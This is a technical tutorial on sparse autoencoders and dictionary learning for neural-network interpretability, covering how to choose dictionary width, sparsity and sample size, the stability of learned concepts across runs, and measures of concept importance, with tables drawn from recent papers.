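A wide dictionary can match the error of a narrow one by leaving its extra concepts unused. Likewise, an SAE that may use 64 concepts per token can do at least as well as one limited to 32. The lowest achievable error therefore never rises as the width or the limit on concepts per token grows, and anyone who went by error alone would pick the largest values their compute allowed. At the extreme, they could use the dictionary of single neurons, which has no error but can have up to p concepts active at once.

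Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the width each time. Five of them are shown here:

| Width | L0 | Squared error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
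| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

(In the last column, 0% means that the model predicts text as badly as with the layer's activations set to zero, and 100% means as well as with the originals.)

The first doubling of the width cut the error by 18%, helped by a small rise in L0, and the last doubling cut it by 6%. The gains shrink, but the error is still falling at the widest setting.

### What the scaling laws predict

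In 2024, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to this pattern, using TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4. With k for the width and K for the number of active concepts, the normalised reconstruction error is

E(k, K) = exp(α + β₁ log K + β₂ log k + γ log K · log k) + exp(ζ + η log K)

The Greek letters are constants fitted to the results. For a fixed K, the first term is a power law in the width k, so every doubling of k multiplies it by the same factor. The second term doesn't contain k, so it is a floor that extra width cannot remove. The fitted γ was negative, so width helps more when K is larger. η was also negative, so the floor drops as K rises.

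Gao and colleagues held sparsity fixed when they measured the effect of width. Other researchers had fitted scaling laws that year to a weighted sum of error and sparsity, which makes the best settings depend on the weight. Constants fitted on one model also may not suit another. In *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, a survey covering neural networks in general, Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) warn that scaling laws don't always carry over to other architectures and training strategies.

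More recently, *Cross-Layer TopK* varied one setting at a time and found that the unexplained variance fell in proportion to k^−0.16 as the width k grew from 8,192 to 32,768, and to K^−0.13 as K grew from 5 to 20. Doubling the width therefore removes about 11% of the unexplained variance, and doubling K removes about 9%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance through width alone would take a dictionary 76 times as wide, far beyond the range tested.

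Laws like these help with budgeting because they predict the error of a large run before it starts, but they don't predict whether the concepts it finds will be good.

### Swapping concepts between dictionaries

Early work on SAEs raised the hope that a wide enough dictionary would contain the model's "true features", a complete list of concepts that can't be divided further. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a complete list and whether the features they find can be divided further.

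To test completeness, they moved concepts from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching:

1. For each concept in the larger SAE, find the most similar concept in the smaller one, by cosine similarity.
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, count the concept as novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise, group it with its look-alikes in both SAEs. Take the smaller SAE's members of the group out and put the larger SAE's members in.

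Between the two narrowest SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 concepts were novel. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two. One novel concept was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was only 0.29 higher, so the smaller SAE was missing something that the larger one captured. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain these differences well, because 94% of concepts had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 when both SAEs had the same width.

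The swaps in step 3 usually lowered L0, since the larger SAE describes the same material with fewer active concepts. Their effect on the error is less clear, because the main text reports that the error fell on average, while an appendix caption reports that it generally rose. Both could be true if a few swaps lowered the error a lot. The 0.7 threshold is also a judgement call, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

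### Splitting a dictionary with a second one

For the other half of the idea, they trained an SAE on the 49,152 concept vectors of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 concepts of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each vector. It split the concept for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. It split the concept for Android, the operating system, into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

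Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six concepts, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active concepts to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have one concept for each combination, which is sparser because only one concept is active, but it loses the separate concept for blue. This goes further than the absorption of "dog" into "labrador", because colour and shape can be completely independent.

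Concepts in a real wide dictionary are at least partly sums of concepts in a narrow one. The best evidence is that Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the most similar ones from an ordinary SAE of about the same width, retrained the encoder, and lost only a little accuracy. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the concept vectors. When GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of the parts, it picked the matching concept out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the four wrong options were random concepts, so recognising the general topic would often be enough.

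No single width was best on practical tasks either. When a single concept was used to classify texts, for example by the sentiment of a review, the best width depended on the dataset. Another test switched off the concepts tied to one class and checked whether only that class was affected. Wider SAEs tended to do worse on this test, though not with every increase in width. The paper recommends trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. It covers only two language models and no SAE close to the largest, which have millions of concepts, but I would not expect more width to undo the combinations, since training would still reward them.

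### When L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value for a given model and set of training texts, and is not just a choice between readability at low values and accuracy at high ones. They argue that a value too low or too high gives wrong concepts. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes concepts that tend to occur together, because this improves the reconstruction. If it is too high, the SAE falls into degenerate solutions that also mix concepts.

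The small NMF example, with v₁ = (2, 1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 2), shows both errors. Samples 1 and 2 contain one concept each and samples 3 and 4 contain both, so the true L0 is 1.5. The table gives the best dictionary of two concepts for three settings, assuming ideal coefficients:

| L0 allowed | A best dictionary | Squared error | Cosine similarity of the two concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1.54, 1.08) and (0, 1, 2) | 1.6 | 0.60 |
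| 1.5 | (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | (2, 0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5, 2), among others | 0 | −0.71 |

With only one concept allowed per sample, the first direction becomes v₁ plus about half of v₂. The true dictionary would have an error of 9.6, so training moves away from it. With two allowed, the true dictionary has zero reconstruction error, but so do many mixtures. The true dictionary is the single best solution only when 1.5 concepts are allowed per sample.

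Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy metric to help find the right L0. In toy models, it identified the correct value. In SAEs trained on language models, it identified the L0 at which sparse probing worked best, where sparse probing means using a classifier to detect known properties of the text from just a few concepts. By this standard, the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

In the example, both wrong settings give concepts that are more strongly aligned, in the same or opposite directions, than the true ones. This suggests a simple check, which is to train SAEs at several values of L0 and look for the value that minimizes the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of concepts. The check is only a rough guide, because some of a real model's true concepts may point in similar directions.

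If the right L0 depends on the width, the idea of a correct L0 is consistent with the finding that there is no correct width. In the example of colours and shapes, the dictionary of six needs an L0 of 2 and the dictionary of nine needs an L0 of 1. An L0 that worked at one width should be checked again at another.

### Dictionary size and unlearning

The most recent large sweep concerns unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four language models facts about invented authors, then trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 concepts on the models' layers. To remove an author, they found the concepts that were more active on that author than on the others and turned down the top 50 to 500. Selectivity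 is the rise in the model's loss on the author to be forgotten, divided by the rise on the authors to be kept.

| Model | Selectivity, 4K | Selectivity, 64K | Rise in perplexity at 4K, forgotten / kept | Rise in perplexity at 64K, forgotten / kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 94.3 / 42.1 | 18.3 / 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 17.5 / 7.0 | 3.4 / 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 20.6 / 12.7 | 108.7 / 21.7 |
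| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 8.2 / 3.0 | 132.7 / 23.8 |

Hatua and colleagues conclude that wider dictionaries help larger models but do little for small ones. They also find that, as the dictionary gets wider, the concepts active on forgotten authors overlap less with those active on kept authors, except in GPT-2 Small.

For Llama, the widest SAE was twice as selective as the narrowest, but it did eight times as much damage to the knowledge that should have stayed, as measured by the rise in perplexity (how badly a model predicts text). A fair comparison would adjust the intervention at each width until the model forgot the same amount of the target knowledge, then compare the damage to the rest.

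Sparsity probably changed too. The appendix defines the penalty as λ times the *average* coefficient, and for the GPT-2 models λ also shrinks as the width grows. If the average runs over the whole dictionary, the penalty on each coefficient is 16 times weaker at 64K than at 4K for Llama, and 256 times weaker for GPT-2. L0 may well have risen with the width, but the paper doesn't report it. So although the sweep is good evidence that the settings matter for unlearning, it only weakly supports width as the reason.

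### Counting the concepts in use

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) chose a width in *ELROND* by counting the concepts the SAE used. They study the range of images that a text-to-image model can generate for one word. They train their SAEs on gradients rather than activations. Each gradient shows how to change the word's numerical representation so that one generated image moves towards another. For the word "monster", they trained SAEs on 50,000 gradients with K = 32 and counted every concept that was active at least once.

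| Width | Concepts used | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% |

Skierś and colleagues took the falling share of concepts in use as a sign that extra width is mostly wasted, and kept the smallest dictionary. That saves computing time, but unused concepts don't harm an explanation, because they never appear in it. The number of concepts in use also rose by 41 to 49% with every doubling of the width and showed no sign of levelling off. We can't tell from the count alone whether the 7,700 additional concepts are new, split or redundant.

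Poor training can also cause a high share of dead concepts. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital records, found that at the same width, 80% of concepts were never used without the auxiliary loss that revives dead ones, compared with 2% with it.

### Two sweeps that favour the middle

In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on networks that outline tumours in brain scans, using dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the layer. The narrowest gave broad concepts that were harder to interpret, and the widest gave split concepts and many more dead ones, so they chose 16. This choice is partly a matter of preference, because they also write in the main text that larger dictionaries give concepts closer to having a single meaning, which many users would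 count as an advantage.

Yeo and colleagues give enough numbers to check the case for a middle size. Their SAE explains predictions of whether a patient in intensive care will die, and each of its concepts covers a few medical measurements during certain periods. They kept the sparsity budget fixed and varied the width:

| Width | Never used | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.3% | 0.137 | 0.711 |
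| 640 | 0.0% | 0.165 | 0.734 |
| 1,280 | 2.0% | 0.149 | 0.756 |
| 2,560 | 23.5% | 0.143 | 0.700 |

Faithfulness is the change in the prediction when the explanation's highest-ranked measurements are replaced. Plausibility is how well the ranking identifies measurements that are abnormal by a standard severity score, where 0.5 is chance. Faithfulness peaks at 640 and plausibility at 1,280, and Yeo and colleagues chose 1,280.

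Three runs of the chosen setting with different random seeds, reported elsewhere in the paper, gave an average faithfulness of 0.140 (standard deviation 0.006) and an average plausibility of 0.739 (standard deviation 0.013). That average plausibility is almost the same as the single result for 640, so the peak at 1,280 could be luck. The advantage of 640 in faithfulness is more convincing, although it also comes from a single run.

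The same caution applies to their sweep of the sparsity budget. From the smallest budget to the largest, the plausibility scores are 0.713, 0.716, 0.756, 0.714 and 0.763, which is not the steady rise they describe. Faithfulness was highest at the second-smallest budget and lowest at the largest.

### Choosing settings without the labels

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied whether a network trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, represents physical quantities such as the brightness of an event. They tried widths of 2, 4 and 8 times the layer's 256 neurons and K = 8, 16 and 32. They chose a width of 4 times and K = 16 using measures that involve no physics labels, including reconstruction error, dead concepts and how well the autoencoder preserved the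 network's predictions. With K = 8, the autoencoder reconstructed activations less well and used less of the dictionary, while K = 32 made the concepts denser for very little gain.

If they had instead kept the setting whose concepts best matched brightness, the match would have been partly a product of the search, and they couldn't have used it as evidence that the network represents brightness. If each of nine settings had an independent 5% chance of a spurious match, there would be a 37% chance of at least one.

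They also split a million events into five separate sets: 75% for training, 10% for choosing the settings, 7% for finding candidate concepts, 6% for confirming them and 2% for testing their effect on predictions. Four SAEs trained from different seeds all explained about 99.4% of the variance and had no dead concepts. SAEs with similar error may still learn different concepts, so they checked separately which findings recurred across the seeds.

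Avoiding labels makes sense when the goal is to discover what a model represents. When the goal is to build a tool, such as a detector for harmful text, it is fine to choose the settings by how well the detector works, as long as the final score comes from data that wasn't used to train the detector or choose the settings.

### A procedure for both settings

1. Decide what the concepts are for and which score will judge them. Set aside data for the final test now. If the aim is to show that the model represents something, keep the labels for it out of steps 2 to 4.
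2. Pick three or four widths, each two to four times the last. For a general-purpose dictionary, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the number of neurons is a reasonable range. For a single word or class, start at 1 or 2 times. Use TopK or BatchTopK so that L0 stays put while the width changes, and check that the training data is large enough for the widest dictionary.
3. Count the dead concepts on data that the SAE wasn't trained on. If there are many, add or strengthen the auxiliary loss before blaming the width. If they remain, the extra width is costing money without adding concepts, and a narrower dictionary will probably do.
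4. At each remaining width, train with several values of L0, such as 16, 32, 64 and 128, and compare the average absolute similarity between live concepts. Compare only SAEs of the same width, since the number of concepts can affect the average. If there is no clear minimum, carry two values forward.
5. Run the test from step 1 on what is left, with at least three seeds per setting. For unlearning or steering, match the strength of the intervention first. Take the narrowest dictionary whose score is within the seed-to-seed variation of the best, then score it once on the data set aside at the start.

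## How many samples are needed

The table A can have enough rows in three senses: adding more no longer reduces the reconstruction error on new data, repeating the extraction finds the same concepts, or the table contains enough examples of the rare concepts. It can be large enough in the first sense but far too small in the other two.

The error has to be measured on samples the solver hasn't seen. In the NMF example where the table held only samples 3 and 4, those two rows could serve as the concepts with no error, but they leave an error of 28% of the squared length on samples 1 and 2. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, warn that scarce data can produce overfitted concepts of this kind, and suggest in that case defining the dictionary by a formula, for example as a set of edge filters. That works for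 pixels, but nobody has a formula for the concepts in a hidden layer.

### Waiting for a rare concept

Suppose a concept is present in 1 of every 1,000 samples. The probability that 1,000 independent random samples contain no example of it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 samples. A single example is also very little to learn a direction from, and a person needs several to label the concept.

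| How common the concept is | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one example | Samples for a 95% chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,570 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 157,000 |

Even ten examples don't guarantee that the dictionary will include the concept, because representing a rare concept reduces the total squared error only slightly. If a concept accounts for 0.1% of A's squared length in a random table of 1,000 rows, it will account for about 0.1% in one of 100,000 rows too. More random data gives a better estimate of that share but doesn't raise it. A larger k can help, and so can adding samples that are likely to contain the concept. A random table is still needed to measure how common each concept is, because the added samples distort the frequencies.

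### Crops and tokens from the same source

The calculations above assume independent samples, but crops from one photograph are not independent because they share lighting, a background and often an object. Tokens from one document are not independent either, because they share a topic and attention mixes information between them.

Cutting 100 photographs into 16 crops each gives a table of 1,600 rows. If a concept appears independently in 1 of 1,000 crops, there is a 20% chance that no row contains it. If it instead appears in 1 of 1,000 photographs and fills every crop of those photographs, that chance rises to 90%, because the table has only 100 independent samples.

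Most concepts are somewhere in between. For n photographs with m crops each, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of samples as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between crops of the same photograph. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,600 crops are worth about 190 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.1 they are worth 640. The correlation differs between concepts. Snow probably fills most crops of a winter photograph, while a shovel's handle appears in a few.

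Dependence also affects what people see when they label a concept. Ten top crops from one photograph look like strong agreement but are only one example. For this reason, Kondapaneni and colleagues show at most one patch per image when they illustrate how two models differ on a concept. The same limit would be sensible for any set of top crops.

### The sizes researchers have used

| Study | Data | Basis for the size |
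|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues (ACE) | 50 images per class, giving 7,250 segments | adopted |
| Bhusal and colleagues (FACE) | at least 1,000 images per class | adopted |
| Fel and colleagues (2023 comparison) | 16,000 images per class, with folds of 1,000 images for stability | stability measured at one fold size |
| Shafran and colleagues (semi-NMF on MLP neurons) | 200 sentences, or perhaps 4,000 tokens | adopted |

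Most of these sample sizes seem to be conventions. Fel and colleagues come closest to testing one, since their stability measure compares dictionaries learned from different subsets of the data. But they used only folds of 1,000, so their results don't show whether 500 would have worked as well or 5,000 much better.

The folds may not be independent either. The 16,000 images were presumably crops, about 12 from each photograph. If the folds were random sets of crops, nearly every photograph would have crops in several folds, and the concepts found in different folds would agree more than if each fold had used new photographs.

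### What theory guarantees

Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, derived bounds that cover NMF, k-means, PCA and sparse coding. They ask how far the average loss on n samples can be from the expected loss on new data, where the loss is half the squared reconstruction error. For NMF, they scale the data so that no row is longer than 1 and assume that the rows are independent. With high probability, the gap is then at most about

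√(β/n) · (0.71·√(log n) + 0.35), where β = pk·log(12√(8pk)).

The bound here uses the smaller of the paper's two constants and leaves out a small term for the probability of failure. It depends mainly on pk, the number of entries in the dictionary. It shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes a little over four times as many samples. It also holds for every permitted dictionary at once, so it covers whatever a solver returns, including a poor local solution.

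For 2,048 neurons and 25 concepts, β is about 458,000. The loss can't exceed 0.5, because setting all coefficients to zero gives a loss of 0.5. The bound doesn't fall below 0.5 until n is about 20 million, so it guarantees nothing for a table of 16,000 crops.

Gribonval and colleagues say their bounds are pessimistic. The proof covers the space of all dictionaries with small balls and adds up the probability of failure over every ball, which they call rather crude. The proof also has to hold for the least favourable data. The best example is PCA, where their general approach gives a factor of pk − k(k + 1)/2, or 50,875 in this example, while an earlier, more specialised analysis gives k, or 25. For NMF, they point to an older bound that grows with k³ and doesn't depend on the number of neurons. That bound is better when p is larger than k², as it is here.

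A much tighter bound would show that a dictionary reconstructs new data about as well as the data it was learned from. It would not show that the dictionary is stable, because two quite different dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well.

### Reconstruction settles before the concepts do

The best measurements come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B. They trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared the resulting SAEs with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

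Reconstruction needed little data. With 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma recovered 0.7 percentage points less of the model's prediction loss than the reference. With 50 million, the gap was 0.2 points and no longer statistically significant. More data did not steadily improve results on tests of whether single concepts could classify text or whether removing them had a specific effect.

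Absorption got worse with more training for the ReLU SAEs on Gemma. Their score for avoiding absorption was 0.098 lower at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, and 0.030 lower than at 50 million. This fits Dorrell's argument that the best solution under a sparsity penalty contains absorption, since more training would bring the SAE closer to that solution.

Ghosh's team then matched the concepts in each dictionary one-to-one with those in the reference, once by the encoder's rows and once by the concept vectors. They counted a concept as strictly matched if both methods chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

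| Model | SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The share of strict matches was still rising at 50 million tokens in every row. Without the similarity threshold, the two methods already matched 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK concepts to the same partner at 5 million tokens. But this agreement is little evidence by itself that the paired concepts are the same. In one moderately similar pair, the concept from the smaller run responded to words about cancer and medical research, and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

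The main result is convincing, but three details make the percentages hard to interpret:

- **There is no ceiling to compare with.** The matching tables don't include a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens from another random start, so we can't tell how close 29% is to the best possible. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier result in which two SAEs for Llama 3 8B with different starts shared only 30% of their concepts.
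- **The runs seem to share a random start.** In two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, the concept has the same index in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 concepts, that would hardly happen by chance. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared start rather than from the data.
- **The small runs may have trained for less time.** The paper says that the number of training steps was the same for every budget, but also that each activation was used only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations fill only 2,441 batches, fewer than the 5,000 steps over which the sparsity setting is phased in. If the second statement is right, the low match at 5 million reflects short training as well as little data.

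The token counts also make small datasets look better than they are. Ghosh and colleagues got their 5 million tokens by keeping a random 1% of each batch of activations from the full stream, so those tokens come from about as many documents as the 500 million do. Five million consecutive tokens would come from far fewer. The language model also still has to process the whole stream, so this sampling reduces computation only for the autoencoder.

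The paper includes a theorem on when a run on a random fraction of the data should find the same concepts as a run on all of it. The two dictionaries converge as the data grows if both runs minimise the same objective, the average loss on each sample converges to its expected value, training gets close to the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the concepts. The uniqueness condition is the theorem's weak point because several dictionaries can fit equally well, as in the semi-NMF example, and adding data then doesn't determine which one a run finds.

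### Random or diverse samples

One way to use a limited budget is to choose samples that differ as much as possible. Farthest-point sampling does this by repeatedly adding the sample farthest from those already chosen. Ghosh's team compared it with random sampling at the same budgets.

Random sampling was better for reconstruction and for most tests that remove concepts. Diverse sampling gave concepts that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, as judged by whether a language model's description of a concept predicted where it would be active. For Qwen3 8B with BatchTopK, K = 80 and 5 million tokens, the results were:

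| Sampling | Prediction loss recovered | Description score | Average active concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.4% | 0.852 | 86 |
| Farthest-point | 96.8% | 0.878 | 63 |

The last column complicates the comparison. Farthest-point sampling favours long activation vectors, and on Gemma the chosen vectors were 29% longer than average at the 5-million budget. If BatchTopK's fixed threshold comes from these long vectors, it is probably too high for ordinary ones. The SAE then uses fewer concepts per token, which hurts reconstruction and might also make the concepts easier to describe. A fairer test would compare the two at the same L0.

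In the small example, starting from sample 1, (2, 1, 0), farthest-point sampling picks sample 4, (4, 3, 2), because it is the longest, although it contains mostly the same concept. If we first scale every row to length 1, the method picks sample 2, (0, 1, 2), which contains only the other concept. Scaling first is therefore worth trying when looking for rare concepts, though it also gives more weight to very weak activations that may be mostly noise.

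### Disagreement that more data doesn't remove

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how much the random start alone changes the concepts. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, from one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 concepts and K = 64. For each concept in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a concept with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a concept stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

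After a billion tokens, 52% of the concepts were stable and 10% were unstable. As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, so going from one billion to 10 billion tokens removed only about a fifth of the unstable concepts.

Losing an unstable concept does little harm to the reconstruction. Unstable concepts were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov's team switched off four times as many unstable concepts as stable ones, but this still damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than switching off the stable ones. Unstable concepts also responded more often to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11%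 for stable concepts.

The unstable concepts from different runs span much the same region of activation space, so they aren't pure noise. Each run seems to divide that region differently. An artificial dataset with 100 true concepts in 32 dimensions shows how this can happen. Twenty of the concepts lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every start, but a concept from the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, so more samples wouldn't make the SAEs converge on one set.

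The evidence for this explanation is weaker in GPT-2 itself. The unstable concepts there have an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable concept arises this way.

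The type of SAE matters more than another few billion tokens:

| SAE | Active concepts | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable but reconstructs activations the least accurately. Another way to improve stability is to combine runs. Gerasimov's team pooled the concepts of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used those most likely to reappear as the starting dictionary for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had more stable concepts. This method requires training the other SAEs first.

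Stability also helps detect problems that automatic descriptions miss. For SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable concepts fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the SAEs' concepts could still get high scores.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which concepts would reappear in others. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 concepts on Pythia 70M from three random starts, using up to a billion tokens. The share of concepts with a match in both other runs was 64% with K = 64, 56% with K = 128, and only 3% with K = 256. With K = 256, 69% of the concepts were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

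Their classifier uses six statistics for each concept: how often it is active, how strongly it is active, how much the error rises without it, the length of its encoder row, its encoder constant, and its "neighbour crowding", which is its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random stable concept above a random unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.869 with all six statistics, 0.816 with crowding alone and 0.610 with frequency alone. Frequency is therefore a poor guide to which concepts will return, even though unstable concepts tend to be rarer.

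Lim's team found that crowded concepts were more stable. They had expected the reverse, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to divide it differently. Matched concepts were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches showed almost no correlation. This is evidence that a crowded concept doesn't simply match any nearby direction in the other run. The team suggests that isolated concepts may be leftovers of the random start. This is plausible because random directions in a layer of 512 neurons are nearly at right angles, so a concept that has barely moved would have no close neighbours.

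A classifier fitted on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on Pythia 410M as one fitted on that model (0.819 against 0.831). On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 with the statistics rescaled to suit the new model, but 0.414, worse than guessing, without rescaling. It transferred poorly across training budgets, scoring 0.697 when fitted at 50 million tokens and applied at a billion.

The scores exclude concepts that matched in only one of the other two runs, which are presumably the hardest to classify. The label is also fairly lenient, since a concept that reappears in 80% of runs has a 64% chance of matching in both and counting as stable. Fitting the classifier still requires training several SAEs once, so repeating the run is simpler for a small dictionary. Lim's team, like Gerasimov's, fed every run the same data in the same order, so neither study shows whether the concepts would reappear if the data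 changed.

### A procedure with nested subsets

1. **Split by source.** Set aside some whole photographs or documents for testing. Divide the rest into two halves, again without splitting any source.
2. **Draw nested subsets from one half.** For one class of images, use 80, 160, 320 and 640 photographs, where each set contains the previous one. Any change then comes from added data rather than from a different draw. For a large SAE, 5, 20, 80 and 320 million tokens is a reasonable range.
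3. **Refit at each size.** Keep the layer, k and L0 fixed, and use at least three random starts. For an SAE, also keep the number of training steps fixed, even if the smaller sets have to repeat their data.
4. **Measure the error on the test sources.** All the dictionaries have the same k, so this comparison is fair.
5. **Match the concepts.** Compare each size with the next, and compare the random starts with one another at the same size. The second comparison shows how much agreement to expect when the data doesn't change at all.
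6. **Check on the other half.** Nested sets share half their data, which inflates their agreement. Fit the largest size once more on the half that hasn't been used yet, and match those concepts too.

The number of samples needed depends on the purpose. For reconstruction, there are enough when doubling the data hardly changes the test error. For explaining a decision with particular concepts, there are enough when those concepts reappear from other random starts and in the other half of the data, even if the rest of the dictionary is still changing. For finding rare concepts, one has to decide how rare a concept may be and then use the table of frequencies above, counting photographs or documents instead of crops or tokens. With 1,300 photographs in an ImageNet class, there is a 27% chance that a concept found in 1 of 1,000 photographs doesn't occur at all, and only finding more photographs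 can reduce that chance.

If different starts disagree at every sample size and the disagreement has stopped shrinking, more data is unlikely to help. It makes more sense to change k or the method, or to report the group of related concepts instead of a single one. If the starts agree but the two halves of the data don't, the table is still too small or the halves contain different kinds of sources.

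## From concepts to the explanation of a decision

A dictionary describes what a layer's activations contain, but much of that content may not affect the model's output. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. A grass concept can help to rebuild the activations even if the model would recognise the dog without it. NMF can't distinguish the two cases, because its objective doesn't include g, the rest of the network. People can't distinguish them by looking at the crops either, and they tend to trust the concepts that make sense to them.

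### Contributions in the linear case

Suppose the three neurons of the small example feed directly into the class scores, and one class has the weights w = (3, 1, −1). Its score is w·a, so each unit of a concept adds a fixed amount:

- v₁ = (2, 1, 0) adds 3·2 + 1·1 = 7
- v₂ = (0, 1, 2) adds 1·1 − 1·2 = −1

Sample 4, (4, 3, 2), contains two units of v₁ and one of v₂, so it scores 14 − 1 = 13.

The concept v₂ lowers the score even though its entries and coefficient are all non-negative. NMF makes each concept's contribution to the activations non-negative, but the class weights can have either sign, so a high coefficient is not evidence that a concept supports the class. A concept along (0, 1, 1) would add 1 − 1 = 0 to the score at any strength, like the grass.

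### Five measures of importance

If several layers follow, there is no single list of weights to multiply by. The usual approach is to vary the coefficients u, rebuild the activations as Vu, and measure how the class score s(u) = g(Vu) changes. The compute requirements below are for one image and 25 concepts.

| Measure | Importance of concept j | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directional derivative | ∂s/∂uⱼ | 1 gradient |
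| Gradient times input | uⱼ · ∂s/∂uⱼ | 1 gradient |
| Occlusion | s(u) − s(u with uⱼ set to 0) | 26 runs of g |
| Integrated gradients | uⱼ · (average of ∂s/∂uⱼ on the straight path from 0 to u) | about 30 gradients |
| Total Sobol index | share of the score's variance that remains when only concept j varies | about 830 runs of g |

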